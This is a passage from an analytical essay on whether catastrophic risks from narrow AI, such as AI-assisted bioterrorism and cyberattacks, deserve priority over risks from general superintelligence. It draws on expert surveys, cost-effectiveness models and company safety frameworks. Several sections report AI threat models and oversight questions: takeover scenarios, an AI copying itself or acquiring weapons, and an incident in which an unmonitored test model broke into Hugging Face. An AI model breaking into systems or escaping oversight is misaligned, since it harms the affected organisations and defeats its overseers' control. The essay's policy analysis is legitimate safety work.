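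*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the research organisation GovAI, reaches a similar number by a different method. It estimates that if AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped substantially with the rest of an attack, the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. The report equates this to about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies roughly two million deaths per epidemic. Such an epidemic would be a disaster on the scale of a major war, but it would kill only about one person in 4,000 worldwide.

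### Wider surveys of AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute also asks a regular panel about AI in general. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's answers from May and June 2026 and again defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert gives a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 if AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, and a 10% chance if AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

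The slow scenario is closer to narrow AI, although an assistant that helps with many kinds of work is still general. The median expert therefore thinks that more limited AI could plausibly kill over 800 million people, and that more general AI is about five times as likely to do so. The panel did not forecast extinction. These medians also don't separate misuse from loss of control, a distinction that matters for deciding what to work on.

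A survey by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland produced much higher estimates. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over the five years to late 2030. The experts answered anonymously in three rounds and could revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. Assuming governments and companies took no further precautions, the experts gave a 21.0% chance of catastrophe from AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks and a 21.5% chance from AI with dangerous capabilities. Assuming practical, cost-effective precautions, both estimates fell to about 12%.

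Saeri and colleagues count an outcome as catastrophic if it kills more than a million people, costs more than $100 billion, or does intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy. These are therefore not probabilities of extinction, or even necessarily of mass death. Hurricane Katrina, for example, caused more than $100 billion of damage in 2005 and killed fewer than 2,000 people. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opens with a one-in-five chance of harm that "could kill millions" and lists the thresholds further down.

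The weapons category also combines biological, chemical and nuclear weapons with malware and autonomous weapons, so the 21.0% is not a forecast for any one of them. The category overlaps with dangerous capabilities too, so adding the two figures would count some disasters twice. Saeri and colleagues describe the results as a summary of expert belief, not frequencies checked against events.

Their figures may also be higher because they report means, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians. A few very high estimates can raise a mean substantially. If nine experts say 5% and one says 95%, the mean is 14% but the median is 5%.

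Most of the gap probably comes from the thresholds. The median expert on the institute's panel gave a 0.08% chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2030 if progress was slow, and a 1% chance if it was rapid. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasters in earlier tournaments gave between a 0.01% and 0.35% chance of an event with 800 million deaths by 2030. But their own survey would count a cyberattack that cost $100 billion even if nobody died.

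## How much does an upper bound on severity matter for priorities?

A disaster that kills almost everyone and one that kills everyone have nearly the same death toll, but some moral views treat the difference between them as the most important in ethics. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued for this view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. He asked whether the difference between peace and the first war is larger or smaller than the difference between the two wars.

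The step from peace to 99% of people dead involves far more deaths than the step from 99% to 100%. With 8.3 billion people alive, the first would kill about 8.2 billion and the second only 83 million more. Parfit nevertheless thought the second step mattered much more, because the survivors could have descendants for as long as the Earth stayed habitable, and extinction would prevent all of those lives. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* lists other losses that only extinction would bring, including the end of every culture and of all art and science.

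Parfit expected most people to disagree with him, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). The British Psychological Society reports that Stefan Schubert and colleagues put versions of his comparison to 1,251 members of the British public, with a catastrophe that killed 80% of people instead of 99%. Without prompting, only 23% judged extinction to be uniquely bad, as Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* The share rose to 50% when people were asked to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they were asked to suppose that future life would be much better than today's. Apparently, many people don't consider the distant future until someone mentions it.

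The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned a view like Parfit's into a rule of thumb called maxipok. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* explains that, under this rule, anyone trying to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. To support the rule, Bostrom calculates that if a billion people could live on Earth at any time for another billion years, there would be 10¹⁶ future lives of 100 years each. Reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then save 100 million lives in expectation.

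Under maxipok, a firm upper bound below existential catastrophe would make narrow AI a much lower priority. A hazard that could kill billions of people but never cause an existential catastrophe itself would matter only if it made one from another cause more likely.

### A worked example

Suppose that over the next century a narrow hazard has a 5% chance of killing one billion people, and a general superintelligence has a 1% chance of causing extinction. Both numbers are invented. Counting only people now alive, the expected deaths are

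0.05 × 1 billion = 50 million for the narrow hazard, and

0.01 × 8.3 billion = 83 million for the general one.

The general hazard is worse, but less than twice as bad. If the same money would remove twice as large a share of the narrow hazard's risk as of the general hazard's, it would be better spent on the narrow hazard.

If future generations also count, almost all of the expected loss comes from extinction, so the comparison depends on how often the narrow catastrophe eventually leads to extinction. If the survivors' descendants die out in 1% of cases, the narrow hazard's extinction risk is 5% × 1% = 0.05%, a twentieth of the general hazard's 1%.

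The break-even point follows from the formula *p* × (1 − *Q*), where *p* is the probability of the narrow catastrophe and *Q* is the chance that it stops short of an existential one. If *g* is the probability that the general hazard causes extinction, the two risks are equal when

*p* × (1 − *Q*) = *g*, or 1 − *Q* = *g* / *p*.

Here *g* / *p* is 0.01 / 0.05, or 20%, so the narrow hazard is the larger existential risk only if more than one in five such catastrophes becomes existential. That would be a very high share for an event that left more than seven billion people alive. But the threshold depends on both probabilities. If the narrow catastrophe had a 50% chance of happening, the threshold would be 2%. If its chance were below 1%, the narrow hazard would be the smaller existential risk even if every such catastrophe became existential.

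Nuclear war is one such case. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over a century at about 5%, and the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 0.1%. If nearly all the existential risk comes from full-scale wars, 1 − *Q* is about 2%. Shulman and Thornley conclude that work to prevent nuclear war is good value for saving lives in the near term but much less so for reducing existential risk. A government with a fixed budget that cared mainly about the distant future would probably move some money from preventing nuclear war to reducing risks from AI and pandemics.

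However, they add that a nuclear war could leave humanity more vulnerable to other existential threats. A narrow catastrophe could do the same. If a pandemic that killed a billion people led to a reckless race to build general superintelligence, and that race ended in extinction, the extinction should count towards the pandemic's 1 − *Q*. An upper bound on how many people a disease can kill directly does not limit this indirect risk.

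### Futures that are neither lost nor as good as possible

The worked example treats any future without an existential catastrophe as a full success. MacAskill and Assadi's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that maxipok rests on a similar mistake. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* calls the underlying assumption "Dichotomy", meaning that possible futures fall into two sharply separate groups, very good and very bad. If that were true, only the probability of ending up in the good group would matter. MacAskill and Assadi argue that people can also change the long-term future by influencing which values, institutions and distributions of power become locked in.

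A commenter on *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* accepts that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, but warns that it could disrupt international cooperation and that the world could lose some of the fortunate features of modern liberal democracy. A narrow AI catastrophe might have similar effects, so a bound just short of extinction matters less for priorities.

The break-even formula can allow for this if 1 − *Q* stands for the average share of the future's value that the catastrophe destroys. Suppose the narrow catastrophe never causes extinction but leaves the long-term future 5% worse on average. Its expected loss is 5% × 5% = 0.25% of the future's value, a quarter of the general hazard's loss, even though nobody would call it existential. The damage has to last, though, because a harsh government that fell after 200 years would have almost no effect on the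 average over a million years.

### The 2017 cost-effectiveness estimates

Millett and Snyder-Beattie tried to put a price on these differences for biological threats. They divided the cost of a century of protection by the number of life-years it would save:

cost per life-year = *C* / (*N* × *L* × *R*).

*C* is the cost, *N* the expected number of events in a century, *L* the life-years lost in each event and *R* the share of the risk that the money removes. Millett and Snyder-Beattie set *C* at $250 billion, based on a World Bank estimate of the cost of bringing the world's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards. The World Bank thought this would prevent at least 20% of pandemics. They set *R* at 20% for ordinary attacks but only 1% for existential ones, because whoever designed such a disease would probably try to defeat medical countermeasures.

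For *L*, they counted 50 life-years per death in ordinary attacks. For extinction, they assumed that humanity would otherwise keep a population of 10 billion for 1.6 million years, roughly as long as *Homo erectus* survived. That makes 1.6 × 10¹⁶ life-years, which they rounded down to 10¹⁶.

In the paper's calculation, saving a life-year would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million by preventing disasters, which kill 10,000 to 100,000 people each, and $25 million to $250 million by preventing incidents, which kill up to ten. By preventing extinction, it would cost between 13 cents and $1,600, depending on which of the paper's three estimates of the risk is used. The paper concludes that reducing extinction risk is at least 100 times as cost-effective as standard biosecurity, and perhaps a million times.

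However, these results skip the range where a bounded catastrophe would fall. The comparison jumps from 100,000 deaths to extinction, with nothing for events that kill hundreds of millions or billions of people. The invented narrow hazard can fill the gap. If $250 billion removed 20% of a 5% risk of a billion deaths, the cost per life-year would be

$250 billion / (0.05 × 50 billion × 0.2) = $500.

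If the money removed only 1% of the risk, the cost would be $10,000. Both figures are well below the $100,000 or so that rich countries often accept in health care. So a hazard that could never cause extinction can still be well worth reducing if it is likely enough.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie also repeated their calculation for policymakers who care mostly about the near future, discounting later benefits at 1% to 5% a year. The cost of preventing extinction rose to between $770 and $52,000 per life-year with the risk estimate from the conference survey, $110,000 to $500,000 with the power laws, and $190,000 to $16 million with the estimate from laboratory research. With the last two risk estimates, ordinary health care is more cost-effective. They calculate that preventing extinction is worth the money on near-term grounds if the risk is above 1 in 10,000 a year. That threshold is lower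 than Ord's estimate but far above the superforecasters'.

### Does a high risk make the future less valuable?

The undiscounted results depend on humanity surviving for more than a million years. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that people who worry about engineered pandemics usually expect many other dangers too. Biosecurity might save humanity from a pandemic this century, only for something else to wipe it out in the next. The original calculation also assumes that money spent today reduces the risk in distant centuries, which he thinks is unlikely. The table shows the cost per life-year before and after his corrections, with a total existential risk of 20% a century.

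| Source of the risk estimate | Original | With other risks included | With protection for this century only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference survey | $0.13–5 | $50–200 | $250–1,000 |
| Laboratory research | $31–1,600 | $12,500–625,000 | $60,000–3.1 million |
| Power laws | $18–50 | $7,100–20,000 | $35,000–100,000 |

The upper figures for the survey should be ten times higher, because Thorstad's lowest survey risk is 0.5%, while Millett and Snyder-Beattie used 0.05%. With or without this change, every corrected figure except the very lowest is above the roughly $100 per life-year that Thorstad gives for the best global health charities. The corrections are much smaller if the total risk is lower. At a total risk of 1% a century, both corrections together leave the power-law estimate at $1,800 to $5,000 per life-year.

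*High risk, low reward* explains the reasoning with a simpler model. Let each century of human life have a value *v*, and let the risk of extinction be *r* in every century. The expected value of the future is then

*v* × (1 − *r*) / *r*.

If *r* is 20%, the future is worth only four centuries. If *r* is 0.1%, it is worth nearly 1,000. Now suppose that somebody reduces this century's risk by a fraction *f*. This prevents extinction with probability *f* × *r*, and surviving is worth *v* / *r*, counting the present century. The gain is

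*f* × *r* × *v* / *r* = *f* × *v*.

Because *r* cancels out, halving a risk of 20% is worth exactly as much as halving a risk of 2%. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only as much as one century, which is a large but not astronomical amount.

The model assumes that later centuries are no better than this one. If their value grew with the square of time, a 10% cut in this century's risk would be worth 4.5 centuries when *r* is 20%, and about 50,000 centuries when *r* is 0.2%. Growth therefore increases the value of the cut most when the risk is already low. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* replies that advanced technology might create enormous welfare in a short time, so even a doomed civilisation could have an immensely valuable future.

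A more common reply is the "time of perils" hypothesis that the risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Suppose the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.01% a century afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, then adds 160 centuries to humanity's expected future. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the same cut adds only a tenth of a century, because humanity would almost certainly die out before the period ended.

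Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting this fall in risk. Some people hope that humanity will become wiser, but few explain how that would reduce the risk by a factor of hundreds or thousands. Others hope to settle other planets. That would help against asteroids, but Thorstad finds it hard to believe that a hostile superintelligence could control the whole Earth but fail to reach a colony on Mars. He doesn't discuss whether AI could end the dangerous period by managing the other risks. This is a large omission, because many people who expect the period to end think that AI would end it.

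Thorstad also concedes, in a discussion of his work, that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong version of the hypothesis would, on many assumptions, make reducing existential risk astronomically valuable again. He sees his argument as one of several that each remove some zeros from the estimate.

Even if Thorstad is right about the length of the future, a bound still matters for choosing between the two invented hazards. The table shows the ratio of the general hazard's expected loss to the narrow hazard's. It assumes that each death loses 50 life-years, that there are 10 billion people in every future century, and that any extinction following the narrow catastrophe happens after everyone now alive has died.

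| Future that extinction would cut off | Narrow catastrophe never existential | Existential in 1% of cases | Existential in 20% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not counted | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Four centuries | 18 | 10 | 1 |
| 1.6 million years | 64,000 | 20 | 1 |

If the future lasts only four centuries, the general hazard is between 1 and 18 times as bad as the other, depending on the bound. Thorstad's argument therefore does more to reduce the gap between preventing extinction and preventing malaria than to make the two hazards equally bad. In this example, a bound stops mattering entirely only if future people do not count.

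### Counting only people now alive

Governments mostly serve people alive today. Shulman and Thornley argue that those people's interests alone justify spending far more on preventing catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least five billion people. They propose a ten-year American programme that includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

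A catastrophe that killed at least five billion people would kill at least five in nine, since the world population is below nine billion. Reducing its probability by 0.1 percentage points would save about 181,500 of 330 million Americans in expectation. American agencies value a statistical life by what people will pay to reduce small risks of death, and the Department of Transportation's lowest figure is $7 million. At that value, the benefit is $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after ten years of discounting at 7%. About 80% of the discounted benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans alive today, and that alone would exceed the programme's cost.

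The weakest number is the 0.1-point reduction in risk, which Shulman and Thornley defend as a low bar but do not measure. On the same cautious assumptions, the programme would cost more than it was worth to all Americans if it reduced the risk by less than about 0.06 points. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate. With that figure, a higher value per life and a lower discount rate, the benefits are 20 times the cost.

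An upper bound hardly affects this argument. If a catastrophe killed everyone instead of five billion out of nine billion people, each person's risk of dying in it would be less than twice as high. For pandemics, the argument does not need a catastrophe on that scale. COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate, so it would be worth spending up to $32 billion a year to cut the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect their pandemic measures to cost less and achieve more. A government could accept their case even if it believed that no disease could kill more than 1% of humanity.

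Shulman and Thornley also think that arguments from future generations would justify too much. If extinction would be an overwhelming loss, a government should accept extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, such as cutting pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies. Voters would reject this. But people who care most about the distant future can answer that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would neglect refuges, which might save the species but only a few of the people now alive. Shulman and Thornley reply that governments should count what citizens are willing to pay to act on their moral beliefs, and that if Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year, the resulting $1.65 billion a year would be enough for extensive refuges.

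They add that going beyond cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk only slightly more, because the best measures would already have funding and each measure leaves less risk for the next to remove. For example, if safer research and early detection would each halve the risk from engineered pathogens, whichever came first would cut a 1% risk by 0.5 percentage points, and the second would cut it by only 0.25. This is a good reason to expect diminishing returns, though it doesn't show how quickly returns diminish.

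Some philosophers go further and deny that preventing future lives harms anyone. *The Worseness of Nonexistence* describes the appeal of the idea that one outcome can be worse for a person than another only if that person exists in both. If so, extinction cannot be worse for the people it prevents from being born, because they exist in only one of the two outcomes. On person-affecting views, which count only harms to particular people, Parfit's last 1% adds little beyond the deaths of 83 million people.

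One reply is that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anybody. Many people also seem to value future lives directly. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey whose respondents tended to judge that creating happy people is good. A person-affecting view can also give weight to what people now alive want for their descendants, culture or life's work, although this would make extinction somewhat worse, not astronomically worse.

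### Very small probabilities

An upper bound on narrow AI is more likely to be a very low probability than a strict limit, and multiplying a low probability by a vast future can still produce a large number. In the invented example, a billion deaths cost 50 billion life-years. If humanity would otherwise last 1.6 million years, extinction costs 1.6 × 10¹⁶. The two contribute equally to the narrow hazard's expected loss when the chance that the catastrophe becomes existential is

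5 × 10¹⁰ / (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 3 in a million.

No evidence about pandemics or recovery could distinguish a chance of 3 in a million from zero. Someone who multiplies probability by severity would therefore give a guess about that difference as much weight as a billion deaths. Philosophers call it fanaticism to let tiny chances of enormous outcomes dominate every decision, and some respond by ignoring probabilities below a certain level. For them, a bound that holds with near certainty is as good as a strict one.

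Ignoring small probabilities has its own problems. Governments spend money to reduce a person's yearly risk of death by 1 in 10,000, and few people call that fanatical. But such policies cover millions of people, so they reliably save some lives, whereas extinction either happens or doesn't. The objection also applies less to general superintelligence than to narrow AI, because a 1% chance of extinction is not tiny. A person who ignored very small probabilities would still worry about it, though they might doubt that their own donation could change it noticeably.

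### A policy that depends on the bound

An upper bound on severity could decide whether it is worth speeding up science. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, compares the gains in health and income from faster research with the danger that it will help people engineer deadlier viruses sooner. In his model, if those viruses could not end civilisation, faster science would be worth it unless the new dangers killed more than about 0.15% of people each year. The available forecasts of such deaths are well below that.

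Whether science should go faster can depend on whether extinction is possible. In one version of Clancy's model, using the experts' estimates from the 2022 forecasting tournament, anyone who values the future at more than 100 years of present welfare should not want faster science. With the superforecasters' much lower estimates, only someone who placed an extremely high value on the distant future would object. A convincing upper bound short of the end of civilisation would lead the model to favour faster science, however much we value the distant future.

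## Should work on narrow hazards come before work on general superintelligence?

Funders and governments often have to divide a limited budget, for example between pandemic defences and research on controlling advanced AI. People who hold the main positions on this choice disagree more about how dangerous superintelligence is than about how bad the worst pandemic could be.

### Superintelligence before everything else

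Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put superintelligence far ahead of every other danger. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers train AI systems without understanding what happens inside them, and so cannot choose the systems' goals. In their view, a superintelligence with goals of its own would have no reason to keep people alive and would take the energy and materials they need. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but nobody would survive a failure to control superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international agreement that stops anyone from building it.

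In a 2023 article for *Time*, Yudkowsky wrote that governments should treat preventing extinction by AI as more important than preventing a full nuclear war. He also wrote that he might exempt AI trained only on biology from a general shutdown if it could not talk or plan. That exemption might cover some of the design tools that Sandbrink fears could make pandemics worse.

This ranking could hold even if narrow AI were able to kill everyone, because a 50% chance of extinction from narrow AI would still be a smaller existential risk than a 90% chance from superintelligence. But it depends on the 90% figure, and most prominent estimates are much lower. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gives 10% to 20% but calls such figures "a wild guess".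 Even 10%, if it referred to existential catastrophe, would be three times Ord's high estimate for engineered pandemics.

### More of the budget for misuse

In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, held an essay contest about AI. One entry argued that the funder focused too much on AI escaping human control and should spend more on addressing the harm people could do with AI they still controlled. It estimated the chance of a catastrophe, assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists by 2070. AGI here means AI that can do all economically valuable mental work as well as a professional.

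| | Through loss of control | Without loss of control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecoverable | 5.7% | 6.0% | 11.7% |
| Recoverable | 3.3% | 10.9% | 14.3% |
| Total | 9.1% | 16.9% | 26.0% |

Some totals differ slightly from the sums because of rounding. On these figures, catastrophes without loss of control are nearly twice as likely as those with it, and the two kinds contribute about equally to existential risk. The entrants wanted Open Philanthropy to keep working on loss of control and add safeguards against AI-assisted pandemics and nuclear war, such as stricter rules for AI in dangerous biological research and policies that give leaders more time before a nuclear launch.

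The 26% is based on forecasts from the website Metaculus. Its users gave a 38% chance that the world population would fall by at least 10% within some five-year period before 2100, and a 46% chance that AI would be the cause if a global catastrophe occurred. The entrants multiplied these to get about 17%, then divided by 65%, their figure for the chance of AGI by 2070, to get 26%.

The entrants split the 26% by imagining futures that varied in how fiercely companies and countries competed, how fast AI improved, whether one system or several dominated, and whether AI tried to do what its operators wanted. For each future, they guessed how often a catastrophe would involve loss of control and how often people would recover. They acknowledged that these were their own judgements, expressed as single numbers without ranges, and one later conceded that they should have consulted at least a few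 researchers.

The table is about AGI, so its second column is not an estimate for narrow AI. Dividing by 65% also assumes that every AI catastrophe happens in a world where AGI exists by 2070. If narrow AI caused some of them in a world without AGI, the 26% would be too high.

The near tie between 5.7% and 6.0% depends on how often civilisation would recover from a catastrophe. The entrants assumed that about 35% of catastrophes without loss of control would be unrecoverable. This was partly because they thought a 95% fall in population would end civilisation, as survivors could not reach the remaining fossil fuels. Rodriguez disagrees about the fuel, and her lowest estimate of the chance of recovery is 97%. If only 3% of these catastrophes were unrecoverable, the existential risk from them would fall from 6.0% to 0.5%, about one-eleventh of the 5.7% risk from loss of control.

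That substitution is somewhat unfair, because the second column includes lasting dictatorship and entrenched bad values, and Rodriguez's odds don't apply to those. However, the entrants counted a dystopia as unrecoverable if humanity had less than an even chance of escaping it within 1,000 years, so a regime that fell after 1,500 years could count as unrecoverable.

One reader replied that Open Philanthropy's biosecurity grants already covered a good deal of work on AI. The reader also thought that the usual defences, such as early detection, quarantine and rapid vaccine production, would work against a pandemic made with AI. If so, a funder could pay for better pandemic defences without treating AI-assisted pandemics as a separate problem. The entrants accepted the reader's other objection, that the essay had ignored cyberattacks.

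### Superintelligence as too speculative

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think superintelligence is a poor guide to policy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations adopt new technology slowly even when it improves quickly. They argue that an intelligent system is dangerous only if it also has power, and that people can limit how much power they give it. They say the most speculative risk they discuss is catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its developers did not intend.

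In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that estimates of the extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide governments. Forecasters have no past cases or accepted theory to base their estimates on, and nobody can check how well they predict such events. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather governments invest in resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Against misuse, they favour defences outside the AI model, because a model that writes an email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud.

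Because the estimates are unreliable, there is reason to prefer measures that would be worth having under almost any forecast. Better disease surveillance, for example, would save lives even if nobody ever built a superintelligence. But resilience helps only if some people survive, so it is a weak answer to Yudkowsky and Soares. This unreliability is no reason to think that narrow hazards are worse, since nobody has a better way to estimate the chance of extinction by an engineered disease.

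An incident in 2026 tested the assumption that people will limit the power of AI in time. Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that, during a test, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on the model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. This was an ordinary management failure with an ordinary remedy, as Narayanan and Kapoor might expect, but it also shows that a leading company can fail to apply a control it needs.

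### Which danger comes first?

Dangerous narrow abilities have arrived before superintelligence. Anthropic already treats its most capable models as able to help people with basic training make known weapons. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. A model can reach this level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. By contrast, Axios notes that the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* did not rate current systems as capable of causing humanity to lose control.

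The longer superintelligence takes to arrive, the more time narrow hazards have to do harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the risk of a large human-caused epidemic in 2028 at 1.5% if AI could match top virologists. If the risk stayed at 1.5% a year for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be 1 − 0.985¹⁰, or about 14%.

The danger that comes first doesn't necessarily need all the money first, because work on a later danger may take longer. Suppose superintelligence is ten years away and it would take 15 years to learn how to control it. Funders who dealt with pandemics first would start the control research far too late. A rule for DNA suppliers or a stockpile of masks may take only a few years to put in place. Timing is therefore a good reason to fund pandemic defences now, but not to postpone research on superintelligence.

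The two dangers could also arrive closer together than this suggests, because general models such as Astra already have the dangerous narrow skills.

### What extra money could achieve

People have a clearer idea of how to reduce narrow hazards than how to reduce the risks of general superintelligence. Making a virus from a digital design usually requires synthetic DNA, and relatively few companies sell it. Checking their orders makes it harder to build a dangerous virus and doesn't require predicting what AI will do. In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make such checks mandatory. Leaders of companies that make synthetic DNA also signed it, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

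Safeguards against loss of control are much less developed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic had the highest at 34%. On loss of control, most companies described open research questions instead of safeguards they would use. The scores measure written commitments, so a company might do better or worse in practice.

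Such a gap in tractability could outweigh a large gap in severity. In the last section's invented example, if 1% of narrow catastrophes led to extinction, the general hazard had 20 times the narrow hazard's extinction risk. A dollar spent on the narrow hazard would then prevent more extinction risk only if it removed more than 20 times as large a share of that hazard's risk as a dollar spent on the general hazard would remove of its own. That is possible if money buys proven safeguards against the narrow hazard but mostly failed experiments on the general one.

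Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that the obstacle to stopping development is political, and that no scientific breakthrough is needed. Some companies have begun to ask for limits. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before crossing each limit. For the first, they would have to show that they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

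The proposal falls well short of a ban and would be hard to enforce. OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Pachocki admitted perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures, and the company has not said how anyone would enforce the limits. Hours before OpenAI's proposal, Amodei had proposed legislation on the pace of AI development. Anthropic had also delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, a decision it described as unrelated to any safety incident.

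How neglected each field is depends on which funders one counts. Few funders publish budgets that separate narrow AI from superintelligence. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated that donors connected with effective altruism gave about $41 million to biosecurity and $40 million to work on AI risk in 2019. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million on a single call for technical research on AI safety, so AI's share may have grown since then. These figures don't show where additional money would do the most good. A funder that already pays for most independent research on controlling AI might do more good in biology. A health ministry that has never considered loss of control over AI might do more good by hiring a few people who have.

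### Would a disaster make people more careful?

A catastrophe short of extinction might frighten governments into controlling AI before something worse happens. Nobody died in the Hugging Face breach, but it had a similar effect on OpenAI on a small scale. The company paused one kind of training for about two weeks, put its largest planned training run on hold and began rewriting its safety rules, though concern about Astra's cyber abilities also contributed. Constantin reports that OpenAI now requires constant monitoring of its most capable models during much of their training. Software examines the model's internal activity at every step and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing required.

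People have learned less from much larger disasters. Gopal and colleagues found that even after COVID-19, no country was prepared for a much worse pandemic. Fear can also lead to measures that experts dispute. The suspicion that laboratory research caused COVID-19 helped build support for a US ban on federal funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which gives pathogens new or stronger properties. In Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), specialists warn that the ban could leave the country less prepared for future outbreaks.

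A disaster could also make superintelligence more dangerous, by weakening society or setting off a race to build more powerful AI. Suppose, using invented numbers, that superintelligence has a 10% chance of causing extinction. If a pandemic had a 30% chance of prompting rules that cut this to 6%, and a 70% chance of causing disorder that raised it to 12%, the average would be 10.2%. The pandemic would then slightly increase the risk overall, despite its possible value as a warning.

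Near misses, public tests and small accidents can give the warning that some people hope to get from a catastrophe, with far less harm. For example, governments could still learn from the Hugging Face breach even if a pandemic were prevented.

### Measures that help against both dangers

Some measures reduce both kinds of risk, so a funder can support them without settling which is worse. Screening DNA orders would hinder both a terrorist and an AI that tried to obtain a biological weapon from ordinary suppliers as part of a takeover. Protecting AI models better against theft would keep them away from criminals and might make it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere. Monitoring can reveal a dangerous action whether a user requested it or the model started it.

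A rule about a narrow hazard can slow the development of general AI. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) required OpenAI to halt further development of a model with Critical cyber abilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. Under this rule, OpenAI paused work on Astra when it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. Someone worried only about superintelligence would probably have welcomed the pause.

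Other measures help against only one danger. Protective masks would save lives in any pandemic, including one started by an AI, but they would be useless against an AI that took power without violence. If "aligned" means only that an AI tries to do what its operator wants, alignment research can fail to prevent misuse, because such an AI would also help a terrorist. A treaty that stopped general AI but exempted biology software, an option Yudkowsky considered, would leave some of the narrow hazard.

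A sensible funder would therefore start with cheap measures that help against both. This only postpones the disagreement about severity, because shared measures have diminishing returns. Once most suppliers screen their orders, the funder still has to choose between, for instance, stockpiling masks and studying how AI systems form goals.

### What AI companies count as severe harm

Companies have already had to decide how much harm is enough to require special safeguards. OpenAI has used three definitions since 2023.

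| Document | Harm that qualifies |
|---|---|
| *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, 2023 | Severe harm to or death of many people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| *Preparedness Framework*, version 2, 2025 | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| *Frontier Governance Framework*, 2026 | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident |

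The lower threshold in 2026 doesn't mean that OpenAI has become less concerned about the worst outcomes. The company wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, and notes that its own framework may define catastrophic risk differently. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) wrote that the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. Three months later it announced the rewrite, but the posts on its *Safety* news page from 7 October to 9 November 2026 do not include a new version.

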